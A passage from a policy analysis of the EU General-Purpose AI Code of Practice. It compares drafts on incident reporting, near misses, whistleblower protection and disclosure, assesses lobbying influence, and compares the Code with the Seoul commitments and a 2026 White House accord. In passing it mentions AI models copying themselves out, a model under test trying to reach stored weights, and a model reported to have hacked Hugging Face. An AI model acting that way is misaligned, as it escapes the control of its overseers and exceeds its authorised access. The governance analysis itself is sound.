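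The Code adds a requirement that signatories send the AI Office a detailed justification of why each model's risks are acceptable. It also makes no exception for competition, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Signatories must also define risk tiers for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's framework no longer tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk.

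METR (2025) published a sample framework in August 2025 that shows how much of this a company could take from existing policies. The framework drew mainly on the Code and secondarily on elements common to company policies, and it included a section on estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers.

For a company that already had a serious policy, the main change was that a regulator could hold it to that policy. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, record any failures and plan how to correct them.

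## What happened to incident reports, staff protection and public disclosure?

A regulator can hold a company to its safety policy only if it learns when something goes wrong. Unlike the first two drafts, the final Code sets firm deadlines for companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most other ways for outsiders to learn of danger became weaker. Protecting staff who report risks was a promise in earlier drafts but is now only an example of good company culture, and companies have to publish their safety documents only when necessary to assess or reduce risk.

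### Serious incidents

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems rather than for the models inside them. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
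- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In the European Commission's first draft, the chairs asked participants whether to use this definition or write another for models, and when a model should count as an indirect cause.

The European Commission's second draft adopted the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but it would have had companies concentrate on incidents that were "more feasible to identify". These covered every kind of harm in the definition except breaches of fundamental rights. Some participants objected, and the chairs removed the passage from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also added reporting deadlines, adapted from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

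In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept the Act's definition and set these time limits for a first report, counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out.
- **Ten days** for a death.
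- **Fifteen days** for the other harms in the definition.

Only exceptional circumstances excuse a delay. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for five years. The second draft had required 12 months, which participants called too short.

The threshold for reporting an incident also fell. Under the second draft, a company would have reported an incident once it had confirmed its suspicion that the model was involved. Now a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough for every type of harm, which matters because it can take months to establish why, for example, a power station failed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the unsigned industry paper, had asked the chairs to limit reporting to confirmed incidents.

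A company might still argue that a blackout was not "irreversible" if engineers restored power the next day. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights, and it takes precedence over competing readings of the Code. A company could therefore claim that a theft with no visible victims doesn't qualify, although that reading would leave the five-day deadline with little purpose.

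Overall, the chairs considerably strengthened the duty to report incidents, and they said participants broadly agreed that the Code needed one.

### Near misses

The final text defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. An example would be a model under test that tries to reach the company's stored weights but is stopped by the access controls. If the model had got through, the company would have had five days to report a breach.

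The first draft called for companies to report near misses to the AI Office along with serious incidents. The second only encouraged them to report near misses. The chairs explained that the first draft had been inconsistent, since near misses appeared in the detailed measure but not in the general commitment above it. They could have fixed this by adding near misses to the commitment, but they weakened the measure instead.

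The third draft partly restored the duty to report near misses. A company reporting a serious incident would also have had to report any similar earlier near misses it knew of. Under the final text, it must report patterns from its monitoring after release that seem connected to the incident, and near-miss data is only an example of what these might include. If a near miss isn't followed by a serious incident, the company doesn't have to file an incident report about it.

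The AI Office may still learn of a near miss through the Model Report, which a company must write for each model it releases to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. If a near miss seriously undermines that explanation, the company must update the report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. But the company judges whether the explanation still holds, and it has a "reasonable" time to finish the update. A model still in testing may not have a Model Report yet.

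*Key Considerations* called for any reporting of near misses to be voluntary. It argued that it was unclear what counted as a near miss, that the Act covered only confirmed incidents, and that companies needed their limited resources to respond to real ones. The legal point is fair, because Article 55 mentions only serious incidents. The complaint about scope is also fair, since a large provider may block thousands of suspicious requests a day, and some of them could arguably count as near misses.

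But near misses are especially informative about catastrophic risks, because a regulator can't wait for several mass-casualty attacks before looking for a pattern. The chairs could have addressed the vagueness by limiting the duty to cases in which an important safeguard failed or a model tried to escape control. They weakened it instead, although companies must still consider near misses in their own risk assessments.

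### Staff who report risks

Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported, or has not recognised. The first draft had a separate measure on whistleblowing, under which companies would set up complaint channels, protect the people who used them and tell staff about an AI Office mailbox, if one existed.

Much of this is already law. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of infringements of the Act. The second draft summarised what the directive requires:

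- Companies must have secure, confidential channels for written and spoken reports.
- An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
- Companies must not retaliate, for example by dismissing, demoting or harassing the person who made the report.

The chairs had added the summary because a range of participants wanted the main duties in the Code. Others then warned that any difference in wording between the Code and the directive would create legal ambiguity, while several small companies and civil society groups supported a reference to the directive. In the third draft, the chairs moved the summary to material for a recital and added a commitment that companies would not retaliate against "any worker" who told the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks, and would remind staff of the mailbox every year.

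The chairs described this as a modest requirement, meant partly for companies with fewer than 50 employees, which participants feared the directive would not cover. But it also went beyond the directive for large companies. If a researcher thinks a new model is dangerous even though the company has fully followed its safety framework, there may be no infringement to report, so the directive may not protect them. The third draft would have protected them, because it covered information about risks whether or not anyone had broken the law. It also had no geographical limit, and many of the people who test these models work outside the EU.

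The final text has no separate commitment on staff protection. Companies must promote a "healthy risk culture", and not retaliating is the last of seven example indicators. It defines retaliation broadly, including legal action, negative evaluations and hostile working environments, and seems to protect people who publish information as well as those who go to the authorities. Another indicator is informing workers every year about the company's own whistleblower policy, but that example no longer mentions the AI Office's mailbox.

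Listing non-retaliation as an example is much weaker than making it a commitment. A company that had punished an employee for warning the regulator could point to other indicators on the list, such as an anonymous survey in which staff said they were comfortable raising concerns. The AI Office could reply that a company with a healthy risk culture doesn't punish people for such warnings. That would be a strong argument, but under the third draft the retaliation alone would have broken the Code.

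The staff-protection provision is diluted, almost to the point of being dropped. The best reason for cutting the commitment is that the directive already protects whistleblowers and a voluntary code shouldn't duplicate the law, but this doesn't justify removing the part that went further than the directive. Neither of the unsigned industry papers that criticised the reporting rules mentions staff protection, so they don't explain the change.

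### Publishing frameworks and reports

Under the first draft, companies would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on each model. They could have redacted information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would therefore have had to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in knowing it before withholding it.

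SIIA, a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, raised the issue of public disclosure in the first consultation, before there was a draft. It recommended model cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe it and how they tested it, and warned that rigid transparency rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

After the first draft, providers told the chairs that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, so the second draft let providers publish model cards or similar documents instead. The chairs also presented permission to redact commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had already allowed this on almost the same terms.

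The larger concession came in the third draft, which required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The chairs acknowledged that companies already commonly published such documents, but said the condition brought the Code closer to the Act. Their legal reason has some merit, since Article 55 requires reports to the authorities and doesn't mention publication. The complaint about burden is less convincing if most companies were already publishing these documents.

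Hugging Face worried that weaker transparency would hurt smaller actors, who can't easily learn about a large company's model any other way. WITNESS thought the changes to transparency, among others, undermined fundamental rights. CAIDP complained that providers had to disclose only "contact details" and could choose whether to disclose anything meaningful. This complaint was roughly accurate about public disclosure under the documentation rules for all general-purpose models, but providers would still have had to give much of that documentation to businesses building on their models, and to the AI Office on request.

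The final text kept the condition and added others:

- Companies publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.
- A summary is enough. For a model, it must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.
- Companies may remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the benefit to society.
- They need not publish a report on a model that passes the "similarly safe" test, which can also exempt it from outside testing. If all of a company's models pass, it need not publish its framework either.

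The third draft's summaries would also have covered the company's testing methods and its reasons for releasing the model, but the final text mentions neither. This partly supports the complaint by members of the European Parliament in July 2025 about last-minute cuts to public transparency, although the most important condition had been public since March.

The publication rule doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company will normally decide first. It could argue that the public doesn't need a report because the AI Office already has the full one. But outside experts can notice mistakes that a regulator misses, if they have enough detail. For instance, METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the company's public risk report.

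Security is a better reason for secrecy than burden, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get round them. But the first draft's redactions already addressed that risk. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* called the final text a significant step towards transparency and accountability. That is fair with regard to what regulators receive, but the text clearly weakens the duty to inform the public.

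### Notice before training, and early warnings

The first draft called for providers to estimate how much computing power they would use to train a model before they began, and to notify the AI Office if the model would cross the threshold for systemic risk. Providers feared that this would add a duty to make estimates. The chairs replied in the second draft that nobody was likely to start such an expensive training run without an estimate.

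The final text drops the notification measure, but most of its substance remains binding under Article 52 of the Act. That article gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". If the chairs were right about how companies plan, providers usually know before training starts that a model will meet the threshold, so the law should produce fairly early notice even without the Code measure.

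The third draft did not require companies to notify the AI Office of models they would keep off the EU market, but they would have had to consider doing so if they made significant internal use of such a model or used it to develop another model for release. The final text has no equivalent step, so a company could use a very capable model internally for months before the AI Office hears of it.

The loss of another notification is more serious. Under the first draft, companies would have told the AI Office whenever they had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". The chairs asked participants what would count as a strong reason. The second draft mentioned such warnings in its general commitment but had no measure for them, and the third left them out. A clearer definition of "strong reason" could have solved the problem the chairs had identified. If a company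 now discovers during training that its model could help someone build a weapon, it has no specific duty to warn the regulator straight away.

### The regulator and the public

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Full report, normally by release, with redactions only if national security law requires them | A summary, if necessary |
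| Regular updates on the most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions | A summary, if necessary |
| Serious incidents | A first report within two to fifteen days | No duty to publish |
| Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and evaluations | On request | No duty to publish |

Companies must also use the Model Report to tell the AI Office about developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient model design or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. The rule on public summaries doesn't mention these developments.

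Industry had also tried to reduce what the regulator would see. *Key Considerations* objected to documenting how a model's architecture departed from standard designs, saying this could reveal trade secrets. Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The chairs still kept the duty to describe the architecture in detail. The Act requires the AI Office to keep such information confidential, so trade secrets are a much weaker argument against reporting than against publication.

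Companies did win some relief from reporting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* had argued that requiring companies to report on their own frameworks every six months would take engineers away from safety work. These self-assessments are now normally annual, and the rule on sending documents to the AI Office no longer covers them. Small companies may also be exempt from some reporting, so concern for them is not a good reason to ask less of the largest providers.

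Duties to the regulator survived better than duties to the public, but that distinction doesn't explain every change. Provisions on near misses, early warnings and protection for staff who contact the AI Office would all have helped the regulator, yet all became weaker or disappeared. The wording of the Act explains more. Article 55 explicitly requires reports of serious incidents, and that duty became stronger. It doesn't mention near misses, publication or protection for staff who report risks, so provisions on these were easier to challenge as going beyond the law.

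## Did lobbying cause the changes?

Lobbying probably caused some of the dilution, but it can't explain all of it. Several provisions became weaker before any company publicly threatened not to sign, and providers didn't get some of what they asked for. The wording of the AI Act and the lack of agreed testing methods also gave the chairs reasons to cut provisions. Companies used both as arguments, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of lobbying.

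### How researchers measure influence

A group has influence if its wishes helped cause a decision. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the main ways of detecting influence.

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with the final text. It can detect the effects of secret lobbying, because the final text is public even if the meetings are not. But a match doesn't prove that lobbying caused a change, since the drafters might have made it anyway. Groups may also ask for more than they expect to get, so a company that demands voluntary outside testing may be quite satisfied with mandatory testing that has exemptions.

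Process tracing follows a request through to a decision by establishing who made it, whom they met, how the drafters responded and what changed. It relies on documents and interviews, and lobbyists and officials may exaggerate or deny influence. If the meetings were closed, a researcher may find no evidence of lobbying that took place. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and recommends combining the two methods.

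Text comparison identifies wording from a submission that reappears in the rules. A long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but both texts may draw on a third. For example, Google and Microsoft used the same phrase about discrimination, which was also the heading in the second draft. The method also misses successful requests to delete a clause, because a deletion leaves no words to match. Many of the companies' requests about the Code were for deletions.

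Researchers can also ask participants who had influence, but the answers are unreliable. Dür found that in EU trade policy, campaigners and businesses each complained about the other's power. The two groups made the same complaints about each other over the Code.

Comparing drafts can't detect influence on the first draft or on the decision to have a code. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, describes how the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flew to Europe to meet senior policymakers while the AI Act was under negotiation. France, Germany and Italy then backed self-regulation through codes. If lobbying caused that shift, the companies had their greatest success before the chairs began drafting. But SOMO's account relies heavily on a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory, and the three governments also had their own AI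 companies to protect.

### Does business usually win?

Business often loses in EU lawmaking. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) studied 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed Commission officials about 112 disputed issues and placed the positions of 1,043 lobbying organisations and other actors on scales from 0 to 100. They counted an actor as winning if the outcome was more than five points closer to its ideal than having no new law. By this measure, 65 per cent of citizen groups won, compared with 39 per cent of business actors.

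Which side appears to have gained more depends heavily on the starting point. On the typical issue, no new law was at 0, business's ideal was 27, the Commission's proposal was 70, citizen groups' ideal was 100 and the outcome was 50. Compared with no new law, the outcome was 4 points closer to business's ideal and 50 points closer to citizen groups' ideal. Compared with the Commission's proposal, it was 20 points closer to business's ideal and 20 points further from citizen groups' ideal.

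Whether companies gained or lost from changes to the Code also depends on the baseline. They won a good deal compared with the first draft, but they have many more specific duties than under Article 55 alone. Two critics of the third draft disagreed about whether outside testing had become weaker. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, complained that the chairs had severely restricted external audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves. Küsters's view makes sense if the third draft is compared with the first, and the institute's if it is compared with the second.

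Dür and colleagues measured success, which can be partly luck. They found that business did better when interest groups had little conflict and the European Parliament had only a limited role. The Parliament had no vote on the Code, which should have helped companies, but the intense conflict between interest groups should have hurt them. The researchers also believed that, during the period they studied, the Commission wanted more regulation and citizen groups were its allies. By 2025 the Commission was trying to simplify its digital rules, so companies may have had a better chance of success.

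American evidence is less favourable to campaigners. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 264,709 public comments on rules that US agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. It found that text from wealthier organisations' comments was more likely to reappear in the preambles to the final rules. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. A preamble explains a rule and responds to comments, so matching text is better evidence that officials considered a comment than that they changed the rule because of it.

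Expertise seems to explain the advantage of wealthier organisations. Their comments contained more legal and technical detail, which accounted for a large share of the advantage, whereas campaign donations and total lobbying spending did not. The industry papers on the Code show the same expertise. *Key Considerations* goes through the third draft measure by measure and proposes amendments. A small rights organisation with one person following the process could hardly have done the same, even if invited to every workshop.

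### Privileged access

If the providers' private access was the main cause of the changes, the text should have moved closer to their requests, especially on technical details that few others followed. These shifts should also have been largest when the drafting was least visible to the public.

The last four months of drafting partly fit this. Between the third draft and the final text, the chairs removed the unacceptable risk tier and the look ahead during training, and turned the commitment not to retaliate against staff into an example. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) think the concessions were especially significant in the last few months, and report that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct lack of transparency from around the third draft.

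One of those changes closely matches a company request. The third draft included an "adequacy assessment", which a company would have sent to the AI Office four weeks after notifying it of a new model. It would have covered the model's expected capabilities and possible risks, and the company's plans for dealing with those risks. *Key Considerations* asked the chairs to delete it because training would usually still be under way, so the assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted stronger rules than the draft's on sharing information before release. The final text has no adequacy assessments.

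The company side clearly won on this point. But it had made a reasonable practical argument in writing, which the chairs could have accepted without a private meeting.

Other late changes went against the providers. In the same four months, the chairs added the rule that a company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. They also removed the grace period for outside testing and required every company to search for risks beyond the mandatory list. Providers would probably not have asked for these changes if they had controlled the text.

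There is little evidence about what was said in the meetings. SOMO reports that large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day in the first half of 2025, most often about AI. This shows how much opportunity they had, but not what they said about the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) mentions concerns that leading US providers had privileged access and disproportionate influence, but it repeats the allegation from the opinion piece by Nemitz and Oueslati, which it cites as its source.

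### The threat not to sign

Companies could also have won concessions without persuading anyone, because the Commission wanted their signatures. The public pressure built up over the first seven months of 2025:

- **4 February:** Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief, calls the Code "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI code of practice is infeasible* (2025). Kaplan says Meta would not sign it in its current form.
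- **Early February:** Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the Code a "step in the wrong direction". DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Walker objects to the rules on copyright and third-party testing and leaves open whether Google will sign.
- **11 February:** US Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that European countries would make a "terrible mistake" by tightening the screws on US technology companies.
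- **April:** News breaks that the US Mission to the EU has written to the Commission to oppose the Code in its current form. Several European governments also received the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025).
- **By mid-July:** Some European AI companies, including Mistral, have asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission has declined, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports.
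- **18 July:** Meta refuses to sign the final text. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Kaplan blames legal uncertainties and measures that go far beyond the Act.
- **30 July:** Google announces that it will sign, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025).

Some of the dilution came before these threats. The second draft, from December 2024, had already made outside testing conditional and near-miss reports optional, and had let companies publish model cards instead of full reports. The chairs wrote it before Kaplan or Walker spoke and before Donald Trump returned to office. If the threats had caused the dilution, it should have come after them and focused on what the companies had objected to.

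Companies may have made threats in private before then, or the chairs may have expected them. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. This kind of influence leaves almost no evidence, so it is hard to rule out.

Google's objections allow a more precise test of whether lobbying caused the changes. A month after Walker's comments, the third draft made significant concessions to providers on copyright, according to Torchio and Goodger. But the same draft tightened the rules on outside testing, making it the general rule for every systemic risk. The final text kept that rule, with exemptions, and Google signed anyway. At least on testing, Google's threat was weaker than it seemed in February.

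Meta's refusal in February applied only to the draft at that time, which left room to bargain. The chairs then weakened many provisions, but Meta still refused to sign, so any concessions meant to win its signature failed. Concessions may have helped persuade Google or OpenAI, but both also had a practical reason to sign, because the Code offered the simplest way to show compliance with the Act.

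The effect of the US government's letter is harder to judge because the letter is not public. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) cites a person familiar with the letter, who said it called the Code excessively burdensome. The letter also asked the EU to put the whole Act on hold unless it dealt with US concerns. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule in August. The letter also can't explain why discrimination left the mandatory list, because news of the letter broke more than a month after the third draft came out.

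Kroet (2025) reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that an AI Office official denied US companies had changed their attitude under Trump and called them "very proactive". The official wanted those companies to sign, and so had an obvious reason to say this. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, saw pressure from the United States but told Fortune (2025) that it would be "very naive" to think concessions could satisfy the Trump administration.

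The chairs wrote the text. To show that any pressure companies or the US government put on the Commission changed it, we would need to know whether officials passed that pressure on to the chairs, or whether the chairs responded to it themselves. The public documents don't settle this.

Lobbying also strengthened the Code. In late March, Benifei and other negotiators of the Act wrote to the Commission about the Code's treatment of discrimination and risks to democracy, and met AI Office experts the same day. Benifei left the meeting optimistic that the Code would improve. The final text required companies to look for these risks. If a request, a meeting and a matching change are enough to prove corporate influence, they are enough to prove that the lawmakers had influence too.

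### Could the Commission have done without signatures?

In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was in a stronger position than it seemed to think. Some people in the EU had come to judge the Code by how many large companies would sign it, which let providers use their signatures to bargain for weaker rules. They said the Commission could adopt the Code without any signatures, "potentially in a more rigorous version". Companies that wanted to sell in Europe would have to comply with the Act anyway.

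Article 56 of the Act then allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. The Commission could also write common rules itself if no code could be ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate.

The Commission didn't need signatures for either. But the power to approve a code doesn't obviously include the power to rewrite it. To impose stricter rules than the chairs had written, the Commission would probably have had to let the August deadline pass or reject the work of experts it had appointed. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that it would have to propose alternative rules if the large companies did not adhere to the code, but the Act says only that it "may" do so, and a lack of signatures is not one of the conditions.

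As an implementing act, common rules would also have gone to a vote in a committee of member state representatives, some of whose governments had received the US letter or had opposed strict rules for these models in 2023. The rules couldn't go beyond the Act, so the companies would have repeated their legal objections, possibly in court. The Commission would have had to write the rules quickly, with a small technical staff and less help from the companies that knew the models best.

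These objections show that the fallback was slow and risky, but the Commission could still have improved its bargaining position just by preparing common rules in public. Instead, the AI Office official told Kroet that it was important for companies to sign and that the Commission would assess whether they intended to. Companies could tell from these remarks how much the Commission valued their signatures.

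Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that US courts would treat a refusal to follow the Code as negligence and award heavy damages. They cited no case, so this is a much weaker reason to think that companies would have had to accept a stricter text. Their argument is also weaker for future versions of the Code, because legislators removed the option of general validity in 2026.

### Limits in the AI Act

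The chairs often said they had cut a provision to stay within the Act. If that was the main reason, duties with a clear basis in the Act should have survived and the others should have been weakened.

This fits the reporting rules, where the duty listed in Article 55 became stronger and most of the others became weaker. It also fits cybersecurity fairly well, since Article 55 requires it and the final text sets a minimum that the first draft lacked.

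The Act's wording explains the change to discrimination less well. The Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, yet discrimination came off the mandatory list. The chairs also added safety margins and the suggested 20 business days for outside evaluators, though the Act mentions neither. The Act did not require them to drop the unacceptable risk tier either.

Both sides claimed that the Act supported them. In January 2025, Agence Europe reported that eight digital industry associations had complained that the Code would add requirements not in the Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* said the second draft revived ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. The lawmakers who wrote to the Commission in March argued that the third draft narrowed the Act.

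According to Gardhouse and colleagues, legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left them underspecified. The chairs therefore had to choose between several plausible readings, and a well-argued legal submission could affect their choice. Legal limits and lobbying overlap as explanations, especially if legal expertise is as valuable to lobbyists as Carpenter and colleagues found.

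### Immature science

If the main problem was that nobody knew how to measure the risks, we would expect drafters to have removed numbers and fixed thresholds but kept simple procedural duties.

The chairs removed most of the numerical measures, including the performance indicators and the common risk scale, and the final text lets companies describe a risk in words. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* had argued that the indicators would create perverse incentives. The chairs gave much the same reason for dropping them, and it was a good one regardless of who raised it first.

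But a company doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to publish a report, protect an employee who warns the regulator or tell the AI Office about a serious danger. All three duties became weaker. Manipulation stayed on the mandatory list although it is among the hardest risks to test for. The chairs also dropped the grace period for outside testing, which they had introduced because there were too few evaluators. That shortage is unlikely to have ended within four months.

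Immature science can also help companies without lobbying. When there is no agreed method, drafters tend to borrow from whoever has already tried something, here mostly the large developers. Küsters complained that the third draft did little more than codify the current practices of large American technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point, but saw considerable value in turning those practices into a shared standard.

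Cost is a less convincing reason for leaving out stricter duties. The institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the rules on systemic risk covered only about 25 models at the time. It added that testing, monitoring and transparency cost a small fraction of what companies spent on computing power to train such models.

### What companies asked for and didn't get

If companies had captured the process, they should have won most of the points they cared about. *Key Considerations* allows a rough check because it lists specific requests, and the chairs received comments on the third draft before writing the final text.

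| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make outside testing optional | Required by default, with two exemptions | Refused |
| Take manipulation off the mandatory list | Still mandatory | Refused |
| Report only confirmed serious incidents | A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough | Refused |
| Stop requiring reports of near misses | Only relevant patterns, as part of a serious incident report | Mostly granted |
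| Stop emphasising outside evaluators' access to models' internal workings | Access where appropriate | Mostly refused |
| Drop details of unusual model architecture | Detailed description still required | Refused |
| Delete adequacy assessments | Deleted | Granted |

The companies lost more of these points than they won, and some of their losses directly concerned catastrophic risks. The clearest loss was on outside testing, because Google had publicly criticised the rule and several industry papers had attacked it.

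A simple count of granted requests can still mislead. Dür points out that a group may be very influential even if it wins on only a fifth of the issues, provided those are the ones it cares about most. The paper doesn't rank its requests, and its writers may have cared more about the adequacy assessment than about manipulation. Some refusals were also partial, since a company that can use the "similarly safe" exemption gets much of what it wanted on outside testing.

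When Google signed the Code, Google's Kent Walker said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. But he still objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. A company has reason to keep complaining even after a good result, because the Code will come up for review. Still, these are real duties that Google opposed and then accepted.

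The pattern suggests that companies had considerable influence over particular clauses but did not control the Code as a whole. They succeeded most when they could argue that a duty had no clear basis in the Act or that nobody yet knew how to carry it out. Their least success was on outside testing and the catastrophic risks, which several of the chairs had worked on before joining the process.

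## Did other AI codes, written by other groups, come out differently?

Other codes came out differently, but who took part doesn't fully explain the differences. Governments and companies have negotiated several texts without publishing drafts. None of these is enforceable, but some contain firmer promises about halting or auditing than the EU Code does. The strictest text, California's SB 1047, had an AI safety organisation among its sponsors and never became law.

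### The Seoul commitments

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the British and South Korean governments secured voluntary promises from sixteen AI companies in May 2024, including firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the companies, which include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Campaigners and academics had no public draft to comment on.

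The most important promise was that a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the "intolerable" level set in its own safety framework. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* adds that the companies were to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The Seoul text is stricter on this point than the final EU Code, which no longer explicitly requires a company to name a level of risk it would refuse to accept. The most likely reason is that nobody can enforce the Seoul promise. Under the Seoul text, a company that raises its threshold when a model gets close risks only its reputation, while a signatory of the Code has to justify its decision to a regulator.

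The other Seoul promises were looser. Companies would consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The text set no deadline for reporting incidents and didn't protect staff who raised concerns. Companies could withhold commercial information if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The chairs of the EU Code put almost the same test in their first draft but later removed it, so the final Code's publication requirements are also weaker than what companies had already accepted in Seoul.

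In the summit's ministerial statement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have prevented each company from choosing its own limit. But the governments' most recent joint text, the Paris Call of November 2026, contains no such thresholds.

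### The White House accord

The US government has negotiated mainly with the largest companies. In early August 2026, it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and agreed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, but kept the rules private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this. Closed negotiations can therefore exclude much of the industry as well as its critics.

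The two-page accord that followed on 29 September is at least public. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
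2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord's third layer goes beyond the EU Code, which requires outsiders only to evaluate the model. Under the accord, they examine the company's safety controls as a whole. The accord also has no exemption for models similar to earlier ones. But none of its four layers requires a company to stop if the auditor finds that its controls don't work. The accord also doesn't include a slowdown in the development of the most advanced models, for which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the most vocal advocate.

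The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the government had announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called them "a start".

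In December, the White House added deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding", but "voluntary" is the better description given that LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

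Separately from the accord, the government's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). None of the accord's four layers protects staff who report risks. That omission stood out because, as Duball noted, the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face.

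Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an outside critic, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The best argument for the accord is that an audit this year may do more good than a law that Congress can't agree on. The audit's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and the companies haven't promised them access or the right to publish.

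### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

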